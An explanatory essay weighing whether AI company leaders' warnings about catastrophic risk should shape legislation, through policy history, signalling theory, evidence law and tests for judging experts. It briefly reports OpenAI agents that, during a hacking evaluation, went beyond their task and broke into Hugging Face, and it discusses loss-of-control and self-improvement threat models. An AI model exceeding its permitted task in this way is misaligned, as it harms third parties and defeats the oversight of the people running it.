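# Should AI Company Leaders' Warnings About Risk Shape the Law?

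## What have AI company leaders warned of, and what have they asked the law to do?

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI develop rival systems. Since 2023, several leaders of these companies have said publicly that the technology could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control, and in 2026 some of them asked governments for binding rules. Legislators have to decide how much weight to give these warnings and requests. The leaders know their systems better than almost any outsider, but they also stand to gain or lose a great deal from what the law requires.

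Company leaders are the chief executives, founders and other senior officers who speak for an AI company. Current and former employees have also issued warnings, which are separate evidence. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Statutes usually define them by the computing power used to train them. Catastrophic risk means the chance of mass death, very large economic damage or loss of human control over AI, though each statute sets its own threshold. Critics often accuse the leaders of seeking regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry uses its influence to get policy that serves it at the public's expense. Capture can make rules too strict for smaller rivals to meet, or too weak to constrain any company.

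### Licences and extinction, 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that AI could go badly wrong. He asked for a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a developer that failed to meet safety standards.

Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international version. It called for an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, with power to inspect the largest AI projects, require audits and restrict deployment. It also suggested that the leading developers could agree to cap how fast AI capability grows each year, an idea that returned in 2026 under another name. These proposals were for systems that did not yet exist. OpenAI considered the risks of existing AI comparable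 to those of other internet technologies, and it wanted no licences or audits for models below a high threshold.

The best-known warning came on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a single sentence signed by Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence included no probability, date or proposed law, which helps to explain how rivals could all sign it. Davies (2023), in *Google's DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis calls for 'guardrails' in AI*, reported that Hassabis appealed to the precautionary principle at a London conference two weeks later, which he described as proceeding with exceptional care when uncertainty is high and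 the possible impact huge. He said research would come first and the right guardrails would follow.

### From disclosure to mandatory testing

Anthropic backed transparency laws, a much lighter measure than a licensing agency. These laws make developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but do not let the state stop a model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 the company could see that AI might one day help to make biological weapons, or misbehave on its own in ways that threatened humanity. It could not see what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. He says a law based on wrong guesses would have created paperwork while missing the real sources of risk. With transparency laws, legislators could later use what developers disclosed to write better-targeted rules. Anthropic supported such laws in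 California and New York in 2025 and in Illinois early in 2026.

Amodei was still proposing similar remedies in January 2026. According to Semafor's summary, the 19,000-word essay he published that month said world-transforming AI could be two years away and proposed measures including export controls on chips, safety research and transparency rules.

By June he wanted stricter regulation. He said that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had led him to conclude that frontier models pose "very real risks to cybersecurity", which could affect banks and critical infrastructure. He compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs and asked for a regime like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. Independent testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could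 speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that presented unacceptable risk.

The evidence he cites for the change is mainly about cyberattacks. He writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that the risk of losing control may not be far behind. That may be reason enough to act early, but legislators should weigh both claims as forecasts.

### Danger, likelihood and remedy

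The June essay, like most of these texts, makes claims about danger, likelihood and remedy without separating them. Amodei warns that advanced models could help someone attack computer networks or build a biological weapon, or could act against their developers' intentions. His claim about likelihood is mostly about timing. If the long trend of improvement with more computing power lasts another year or two, he expects AI that amounts to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". As a remedy, he proposes an AI regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration.

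A reader can accept the danger in full and still reject the remedy, as Amodei did for years. In 2023 he already believed that AI might produce weapons capable of threatening millions, but he thought binding rules were premature. In his essay, he also gives two objections that a sceptic could raise against him now. The first, which he credits to the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs. The second, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. If testers do not know what to look for, their approval of a model may be worth little and could falsely reassure people.

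Others accept the danger but think the remedy is far too small. When Amodei published a fuller plan in November, Representative Greg Casar of Texas replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in most functions or could threaten humanity. Its penalties include breaking up companies and imprisoning executives for decades, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

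David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, objected to the November plan on grounds that don't depend on how dangerous AI is. He called it regulatory capture because its fixed costs, which big laboratories can absorb, are too high for the makers of small custom models (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). But Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies (Diario TI, *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*), so much of the dispute is about which companies count as frontier.

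Likelihood is the hardest of the three to estimate. In a podcast interview in October 2023, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. At an Axios event in September 2025, he put the chance that things would go very badly at 25 per cent. These are personal judgements rather than the output of a model that others could check, and "very badly" may include many outcomes less severe than extinction.

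Amodei (2026) has since rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a set chance of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices can make it very small. On this view, a law that compels good choices lowers the odds of disaster. The view also depends heavily on the belief that careful building works. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this belief more than he argues for it, and says he can find no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic would notice in time if it were false.

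### Slowing down: July to November 2026

Hassabis had asked for "smart regulation" at a summit in Delhi in February, where Altman also urged governments to move quickly. The American delegation rejected global governance of AI outright, according to Malay Mail's *Google’s AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026). In July Hassabis proposed a US standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, and a coordinated slowdown among the laboratories if major risks turned up, Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reported. He modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American broker-dealers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the proposal.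 They themselves want Congress to create a new expert agency with a wider remit, covering competition and data protection as well as safety tests. Similar warnings can thus precede quite different requests, such as an industry body or an aviation-style regulator.

On 12 September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress in capabilities so that safety work could catch up. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, the beginning of what researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a group of OpenAI's agents, while being tested on their hacking skills, had gone beyond their task and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his forecast that within six to 12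 months more powerful agents of this sort could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one of the few claims in the record with a date, but it is about what such agents *could* do, so a 2027 without such damage would not refute it.

The September plan had three steps: give outside evaluators in each company nearly the same access as an employee, set common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries with government support, and coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let evaluators in. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that neither Altman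 nor Musk endorsed the full plan. President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), and a voluntary accord followed at the White House that month. Altman told the UN Security Council in September that developers should not train a system unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

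Three statements then appeared on 30 November. They contain different requests, though VandeHei and Allen present them as one plea for strict limits.

Amodei asked legislators for a statute based on five principles: risk assessments, mandatory tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a ban on models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The June proposal let the government block a model's deployment. The November plan also covers training and use inside the company, because a model can help build its successor before any customer has seen it. Amodei argues that an agreement among companies would not be enough, since a single firm that refuses to comply could endanger the public. He still calls a full pause "both infeasible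 and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first.

Much AI safety research aims at alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its developers intend. In a memo, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warn that people might lose control even of a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They want limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which can rise as safety methods improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) says that OpenAI would base these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The memo presents its principles as a basis for shared industry standards. According to a passage quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, such standards would keep the more cautious developers from falling behind.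 Altman himself called the proposal "a high-level idea", and a legislator could not yet draft a bill from it.

Hassabis, by then the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for an international agreement that humans must always retain control over AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails, including openness about risks and independent checks on developers. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that Burnham had spoken to both Hassabis and Amodei two days earlier, so his alarm and theirs are not wholly independent.

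The most striking change from the 2023 proposals is how soon the rules would apply. OpenAI's plan for an international authority would not have covered the products of the time, but the rules Amodei proposed in 2026 would govern how companies train and use their next models.

### Leaders who see it differently

Google's leaders differ in how firmly they call for regulation. In *Sundar Pichai*, Kantrowitz asked the chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in October about the drift toward self-improving AI. Pichai thought it "reasonable to be worried" but said the industry was still "pretty far" from the end state. He wanted common standards and independent auditors, as in accounting, and expected regulation to play a role. A month earlier, during the debate about slowing down AI, he had promoted a company blog post about its use in health, weather forecasting and education. The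 Tribune's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai outlines tech giant’s AI efforts* quotes the post's warning against "missed use", the failure to apply AI where it would do good. *We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises an interview in which Pichai's colleague James Manyika was blunter about the law, calling AI too important not to regulate.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, answered the September essay within days. He wrote that every laboratory already has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models safely, and that companies face "significant liability" for harm. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he also said Meta had delayed its own Muse agent without first calling on everyone else to do the same. He objected to coordination but did not dismiss the danger,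 since he urged companies to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of racing toward self-improvement.

Two months later, Meta's own head of AI, Alexandr Wang, sounded much closer to Amodei. He wrote on 22 November that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", and that a good outcome probably required the whole industry to leave its default path, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He described the next year as decisive, but Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) points out that he did not specify what he wanted the industry to change.

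## How much does a warning prove when the speaker gains from being believed?

The leaders who warn about AI run companies whose value depends on what investors, customers and governments believe about AI. A legislator can make two mistakes in weighing this fact.

Rejecting a claim because of who makes it is an error that logicians call the genetic fallacy. Amodei may profit from calling AI dangerous, and AI may still be dangerous. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book against building superintelligence, argues that whether talk of danger makes or loses money has no effect on whether the danger is real. It adds that the book's writers and other researchers gave the same warning years before these companies existed. The writers now have a book to sell, but by their own argument, that has no effect on whether the danger is real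 either.

The opposite error is to believe a claim because of the speaker's rank. A chief executive sees test results that no outsider sees, but nobody has had practice at estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi asks why any expert's judgement that something is true should count as even weak evidence for it.

Amodei's motives are irrelevant when he gives an argument that a legislator can check. But when the legislator has to take Amodei's word, the statement is testimony, and it matters a great deal what he stands to gain and what he was in a position to know. Similarly, a juror can reasonably give less weight to a paid witness, but would be wrong to conclude that whatever the witness says must be false.

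### Why a leader might warn

Sincere belief is the simplest explanation, and old statements support it. According to NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI*, Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk had called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons in 2014. Neither man had today's commercial reasons to say these things. The statements are good evidence of what they believed then, but weaker evidence of what they believe now. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that when Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects as concerns, but not the threat to humanity's existence.

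Publicity is another possible motive, because a warning that a product may escape human control also advertises how powerful the product is. Recruiting is a third, since many AI researchers worry about the technology and may prefer an employer who shares the worry. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. A chief executive with employees who hold these views has reason to sound worried, whatever he privately thinks.

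Leaders may also want to protect themselves from blame. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that they wanted one purely out of altruism, since they would face enormous civil liability if their products did damage (Takoe Kino, *Кризис скорости*, 2026, a Russian news report). Sacks meant this as a reason for distrust, but the motive he describes makes sense only if the companies think their products might do serious harm, so anyone who suspects the leaders of this motive has accepted part of their warning.

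Finally, a leader may hope for rules that burden rivals. Yann LeCun, like Sacks, has made this charge. In November 2025, when he was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, he accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate legislators into restricting open models, which anyone can download and modify. He was replying to a worried senator, Chris Murphy, according to tportal's *Amodei proziva Big Tech, LeCun optužuje za manipulaciju*. In 2023, The Lead's *Are Artificial Intelligence execs more worried about an AI apocalypse* made a milder version of the charge, suggesting that executives expected regulation anyway and wanted to help shape it. Altman was touring capitals to talk about regulation at the time, and he said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if the EU's rules were too strict.

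A person can have several of these motives at once. Someone can sincerely believe in a danger, notice that warning about it helps him hire, and still favour the remedy that suits his company. Proof that a leader is sincere would also settle less than people on both sides tend to assume, because he could sincerely believe a warning that is wrong.

### A worked example

How much a warning should sway a legislator depends mainly on how often leaders would give it if there were no danger. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this and are not estimates about AI.

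Suppose a legislator initially sees a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real. Suppose too that leaders would warn 90 per cent of the time if it were real, and 60 per cent of the time if it were not, because of publicity, recruiting and other benefits. Out of 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 50, and leaders warn in 45 of those. It is not real in the other 950, and leaders warn in 570 of those. The danger is therefore real in 45 of the 615 cases with a warning, so hearing one should raise the legislator's estimate from 5 per cent to about 7 per cent.

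Now suppose leaders would warn in only 10 per cent of the cases where they had no cause to. False warnings drop from 570 to 95. The 45 true warnings are then about 32 per cent of the 140 total, so belief should rise to that level.

In both cases the legislator starts from the same belief and hears the same words. Only the rate of false alarms differs, and the dispute over motives is about that rate. If leaders would warn 90 per cent of the time whether or not the danger was real, the warning would carry no information, and the legislator's belief would stay at 5 per cent rather than fall. A warning would count against the danger only if leaders were more likely to warn when the danger was unreal, and few critics have argued that.

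### What free talk can convey

Economists use the term cheap talk for a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such talk can convey when the speaker knows more than the listener and the two want somewhat different things.

In the simplest version of their model, the danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the speaker knows the number, and the listener has to choose how strict a rule to make. The listener wants the strictness to equal the danger, while the speaker wants it to exceed the danger by a fixed amount *b*, the speaker's bias. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the rule's strictness and the strictness they wanted.

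Exact reports can't survive in this setting. If the listener believed them, a speaker with a bias of 0.1 who saw a danger of 0.5 would report 0.6. The listener would learn to subtract 0.1, the speaker would add more, and the figures would soon mean nothing. What can survive is a report of which broad grade the danger falls into. Heller (2026), in *Cheap talk and strategic communication*, sets out the condition: the speaker can convey *N* grades only if

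2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With a bias of 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two grades and 1.2 for three, so the speaker can convey at most two grades, "low" and "high", divided at 0.3. If he says "low", the listener assumes the danger is in the middle of the range from 0 to 0.3 and sets the rule at 0.15. If he says "high", the listener sets it at 0.65, the middle of the range from 0.3 to 1. A speaker who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 wants a rule of 0.4, which is 0.25 from either choice, so he has no reason to prefer one word to the other. If he sees a smaller danger he does better by saying "low", and if he sees a larger one, by saying "high". Two grades are possible only when the bias is under 0.25. At 0.25 or above, nothing he says conveys any information, and the listener does best to ignore him.

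A grade of "low" narrows the danger to less than a third of the scale, but "high" could mean almost anything above that. So a speaker who wants stricter rules than the listener does tells the listener more when he reassures than when he warns. If he wants laxer rules by the same amount, the line between the grades moves to 0.7 and "high" becomes the more precise one.

So it matters a good deal whether the leaders want too much regulation or too little. If Sacks is right that they want more than the public needs, a legislator should discount their warnings heavily, but if Casar is right that they ask for far too little, the same warnings deserve more weight because they come from people who would rather have said less. The same leader may also want strict rules for small developers and lenient ones for his own company.

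The model assumes that the speaker knows how large the danger is and that the listener knows the speaker's bias, and neither is true of AI. The 2023 statement on extinction was still about as coarse as the theory predicts, but the need for wording that rivals would all sign could explain that equally well.

### When a signal has a price

In the 1970s the economist Michael Spence described how an action can persuade when words can't, using education as his example. If able workers find a degree easier to earn than less able workers do, employers can learn something from the degree even if the courses teach nothing useful. The signal has to be too hard for people who lack the quality it is supposed to show, not just hard for everyone.

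For an AI company, the obvious candidate is delay. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that postponing a model costs the company 3 units of profit. Any leader values being believed at 2, and a leader who believes in the danger also values the added safety at 5. The leader who believes in the danger would gain 7 by delaying and lose 3, and so delays. A leader who doesn't believe in it would gain only 2 and lose 3, and so doesn't delay. Outsiders can therefore tell the two apart by whether they delay.

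If being believed becomes worth 4, both of them delay, and delaying no longer proves anything. A company has more to gain from a reputation for caution when a legislature is about to write the rules. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Democratic victories in the November 2026 midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely by the time Amodei and Altman published their latest statements. A sacrifice made that month is somewhat weaker evidence than it would have been in 2023.

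Leaders usually combine talk with action. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models this mixture, with one channel on which talk is free and another on which the speaker loses something by misreporting. As that loss shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to one of pure cheap talk. A legislator should therefore ask how much a company gave up by each action it took, including the delay of at least six weeks that Anthropic announced in November.

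### Statements against interest

Courts face a similar problem when a witness wants to repeat what someone else said outside court. American federal courts normally exclude such hearsay because nobody can cross-examine the speaker, but they make an exception for a statement that hurts the person who made it.

Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets demanding conditions for this exception. The statement must be one that a reasonable person would have made only if he believed it, because it ran so strongly against his financial or property interests, was so likely to defeat a claim of his own, or left him so exposed to civil or criminal liability. The speaker must also be unavailable to testify. In a criminal case, a statement that exposes the speaker to prosecution also needs clear corroboration.

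These rules govern trials and do not bind a legislature, but their reasoning helps test the idea that a chief executive who calls his own product dangerous must be telling the truth. Amodei does not meet the condition of unavailability, because Congress can summon him and question him under oath, which is better than relying on his essays.

It is doubtful that Amodei's warnings hurt him financially. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Eleven days later, Amodei published an essay calling for a law that could halt development of dangerous models. The Business Times reports that Anthropic's shares rose more than 10 per cent that day. The shares had fallen the week before, and one day's trading can't isolate the effect of one essay.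 But investors did not treat the essay as bad news, so it is hard to call it plainly contrary to his financial interest.

Liability is a better reason to believe the warnings, because a plaintiff might one day use them to show that a company knew of a danger. The legal exposure depends on how specific the warning is. A company admits very little by saying that "AI could one day escape control" and much more by saying that a particular unreleased model did something dangerous in a test, so the second statement deserves more credit.

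A warning often comes in the same document as a request, and the U.S. Supreme Court considered a comparable mixture in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had stopped Reginald Harris with 19 kilograms of cocaine in his car. He admitted transporting it and said it belonged to Fredel Williamson. When Harris refused to testify, the trial judge let an agent repeat the whole account, and a jury convicted Williamson. The Supreme Court vacated the judgment. Justice O'Connor wrote that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth." She concluded that the hearsay exception for statements against the speaker's interest covers only the remarks that damage him, because they don't make the rest of what he says more credible.

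By this approach, Amodei's admissions about Anthropic's own models deserve some credit, but they don't make his preferred statute or his claims about less careful rivals more credible. Other justices drew the line differently. Justice Ginsburg, joined by three others, thought Harris had mixed his admissions so closely with attempts to shift blame that none of them deserved trust. Justice Kennedy would have admitted neutral remarks made alongside a confession, but not clearly self-serving ones. A legislator could read a company's essay in any of these three ways. O'Connor's seems the most useful because it keeps the admissions without treating them as support for the proposals.

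The Third Circuit (1981), a federal appeals court, quoted a warning from the committee that advised on the rules that a person in custody who confesses and implicates someone else may be trying "to curry favor with the authorities". Company leaders have a comparable reason to sound cooperative when they expect regulation.

### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

A legislator usually has to choose between experts who contradict each other. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001), a philosopher of knowledge, asks how a layperson could make that choice rationally without becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

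Arguments are of limited help to a layperson, because much of an expert's case rests on claims a layperson can't check. Goldman suggests watching how each expert responds to the other's objections. If one answers every objection and the other doesn't, that is some evidence that the first knows more, though he adds that a well-coached speaker can give the same impression without the knowledge. Amodei's willingness to state objections to his own June proposal counts slightly in his favour, but the complaint that he asserts his faith in careful building without defending it counts against him.

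Credentials do not settle the question either. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of AI, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Yann LeCun, the third, thinks the danger is overstated.

Goldman cites research on published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. He concludes that a layperson with nothing else to go on should prefer an unbiased expert to one with a clear bias. This seldom helps a layperson choose between AI chief executives, since Amodei and Zuckerberg both sell AI. It does give a reason to listen to people outside the companies, some of whom are at least as worried. David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*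 that regulation was not enough and called for an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium on frontier development. Academics have interests too. Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to win funding, and that outsiders find this kind of bias the hardest to detect.

Track records may be the best evidence, in his view. Anybody may later be able to judge a claim that only experts can judge today. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but everyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A layperson can trust someone who has repeatedly been right about such claims.

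AI company leaders have a respectable record on whether models would keep improving with more computing power. Amodei has said that a group inside OpenAI became convinced of this after the early models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and models did keep improving. The record on dates is less impressive. In June 2025 Amodei said that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and in January 2026 he said that world-transforming AI could still be two years away. He said "could" both times, so neither was a firm forecast, but the possible date moved later as time passed. No one has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes.

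Some checks on these warnings also depend on the companies. tportal describes a forecast by the security executive Kevin Mandia that the first fully autonomous AI cyberattack would come within 12 to 18 months. It concludes that the attack came sooner than he forecast, because Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had stopped a large attack carried out with little human involvement. But Anthropic has an interest in the subject, and an attack with little human involvement is not fully autonomous.

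*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman's line of work, would give up this exercise. It accepts that laypeople are badly placed to settle an expert dispute themselves, but doubts that judging the experts will reliably bring them to a better-justified view either. The results above give that doubt some support, since only the record on capabilities points clearly in one direction, and we can infer little about danger from it.

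### How many separate warnings are there?

Agreement from other experts, the remaining item on Goldman's list, seems to be the strongest support for the leaders' warnings. About 350 people signed the 2023 statement, and in September 2026 the heads of rival companies backed Amodei within hours. Whether this agreement counts as evidence depends on how each person reached it.

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word. He then shows that the problem extends well beyond blind followers. Suppose that X believes a claim and Y then agrees. Y's agreement adds evidence only if this ratio is greater than 1:

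P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is false).

If Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the ratio is exactly 1, even if Y agrees with X only 40 per cent of the time.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, where leaders would warn 60 per cent of the time even without cause, one warning raises belief from 5 to about 7 per cent. Ten warnings would raise it to about 75 per cent if the speakers had reached their views independently, but it would stay at about 7 per cent if nine of them merely echoed the first.

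The leading companies are closely connected. Amodei was a vice president of research at OpenAI before he left to found Anthropic, and Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman. The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide* quotes enthusiastic support for Amodei's essay from Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, who now works for Anthropic. It also describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies. Musk had a financial tie to Amodei when he agreed with him, since Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's for data-centre capacity, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

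These links make full independence implausible, but they don't mean that everyone is merely repeating someone else. Goldman allows that a person's agreement can count if they examined the original speaker's reasons and could have rejected them. Altman said that slowing down had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks before he endorsed the essay, and by then OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run after its own security incidents. Nadella attached the condition that a handful of companies must not end up controlling AI oversight, and someone who disagrees in part has probably done some thinking. Musk's "Dario is right" shows no sign of that, though his own warnings predate Anthropic.

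A different distortion comes from who founds AI companies. Starting one makes sense mainly to people who already expect AI to become extremely powerful. The heads of these companies would therefore share that expectation even if most other informed people thought it wrong, so their agreement is only weak evidence for it. In Amodei's account, for example, the group at OpenAI already believed in scale, and that safety work had to accompany it, before they founded Anthropic.

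Selection's effect on beliefs about danger is harder to predict. People who think catastrophe is nearly certain tend to stay away from these companies or leave them, as Coxon did. Those who remain in charge probably expect very powerful AI and think they can handle it better than others. If so, selection inflates their estimates of what AI will be able to do and may lower their estimates of the risk.

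### What leaders know and what they can only guess

Leaders do have knowledge that outsiders lack, most of it about models their companies have built and tested. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, a claim that specialists could examine. Experts noted that the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, VandeHei and Allen report, but cryptographers were still alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. Outsiders could therefore identify the claim's limits and confirm that it mattered.

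Economists treat this kind of communication separately from cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a line of theory that assumes speakers can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Under that assumption, a listener who knows that a company has unpublished test results can infer that they don't help its case, because the company would have published results that did. This reasoning fails if outsiders don't know which tests the company ran. A company could publish the alarming results and withhold the reassuring ones, or do the reverse, without saying anything false.

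In August 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of AI risk from "very low" to "low", NDTV reports. The company presumably had private evidence for the change, but a reader who sees only the two labels can't tell how strong that evidence was.

Inside knowledge improves a guess about a long-run probability, such as Amodei's 25 per cent, only to the extent that the future depends on facts about present models.

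For *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them, and two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. On existential risk, the study found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and seldom about present facts. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree on the current state of the technology and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

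The guests of one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, and what people say in an interview may differ from their private reasoning. But if legislators' witnesses divide along similar lines, the companies' private knowledge will help resolve only part of the dispute. A leader who has watched several generations of models improve has evidence about how fast AI is improving, but his guess about whether a society could recover from losing control of AI has no special authority, because he has never seen one try.

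## Do the companies act as if they believed their warnings?

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed models, paused training and moved engineers to safety work. They have also kept training more powerful systems, raised enormous sums and dropped some of their earlier promises. What these acts show about the leaders' beliefs depends on what the companies gave up in each case and whether a company that cared only about profit would have done the same.

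### Anthropic's delays

In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to be released, might help someone make biological weapons. He was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and rivals were preparing their own models. He ordered more tests, which took almost a week and showed that the model was less capable than the staff had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Amodei called the decision painful, but it delayed the release by only a few days, and a purely commercial company might have done the same to avoid a scandal during a funding round.

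Anthropic gave up more by holding back Claude Mythos. The model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held it back from February to June 2026 and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post by a software developer, quotes the remark.

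Profit explains part of this. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity, and a model that helped criminals rob a bank would have brought lawsuits and government orders. The US government did force Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks that June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. But Anthropic could have had the publicity without losing four months of general sales. Although the estimate of the lost lead is Amodei's own, giving up those sales is probably the best evidence that he believed what he said about cyberattacks.

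The delay that Anthropic announced in November is harder to judge. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no security incident prompted the decision and that the delay will last longer if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* reports that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

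Much of this work protects Anthropic as well as the public. Its models are its most valuable property, so even a company indifferent to human survival would pay to protect them from theft by using restricted clusters and fixing the 18,000 security issues that Anthropic says it found in its own systems. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for moving senior researchers to alignment, although customers also want models that follow instructions.

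Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay, and making a false statement to investors carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models ten days before the share sale. Anthropic is holding back some newer models from general release until it can better detect misuse, but most of the delay affects a model it could not have sold this year anyway.

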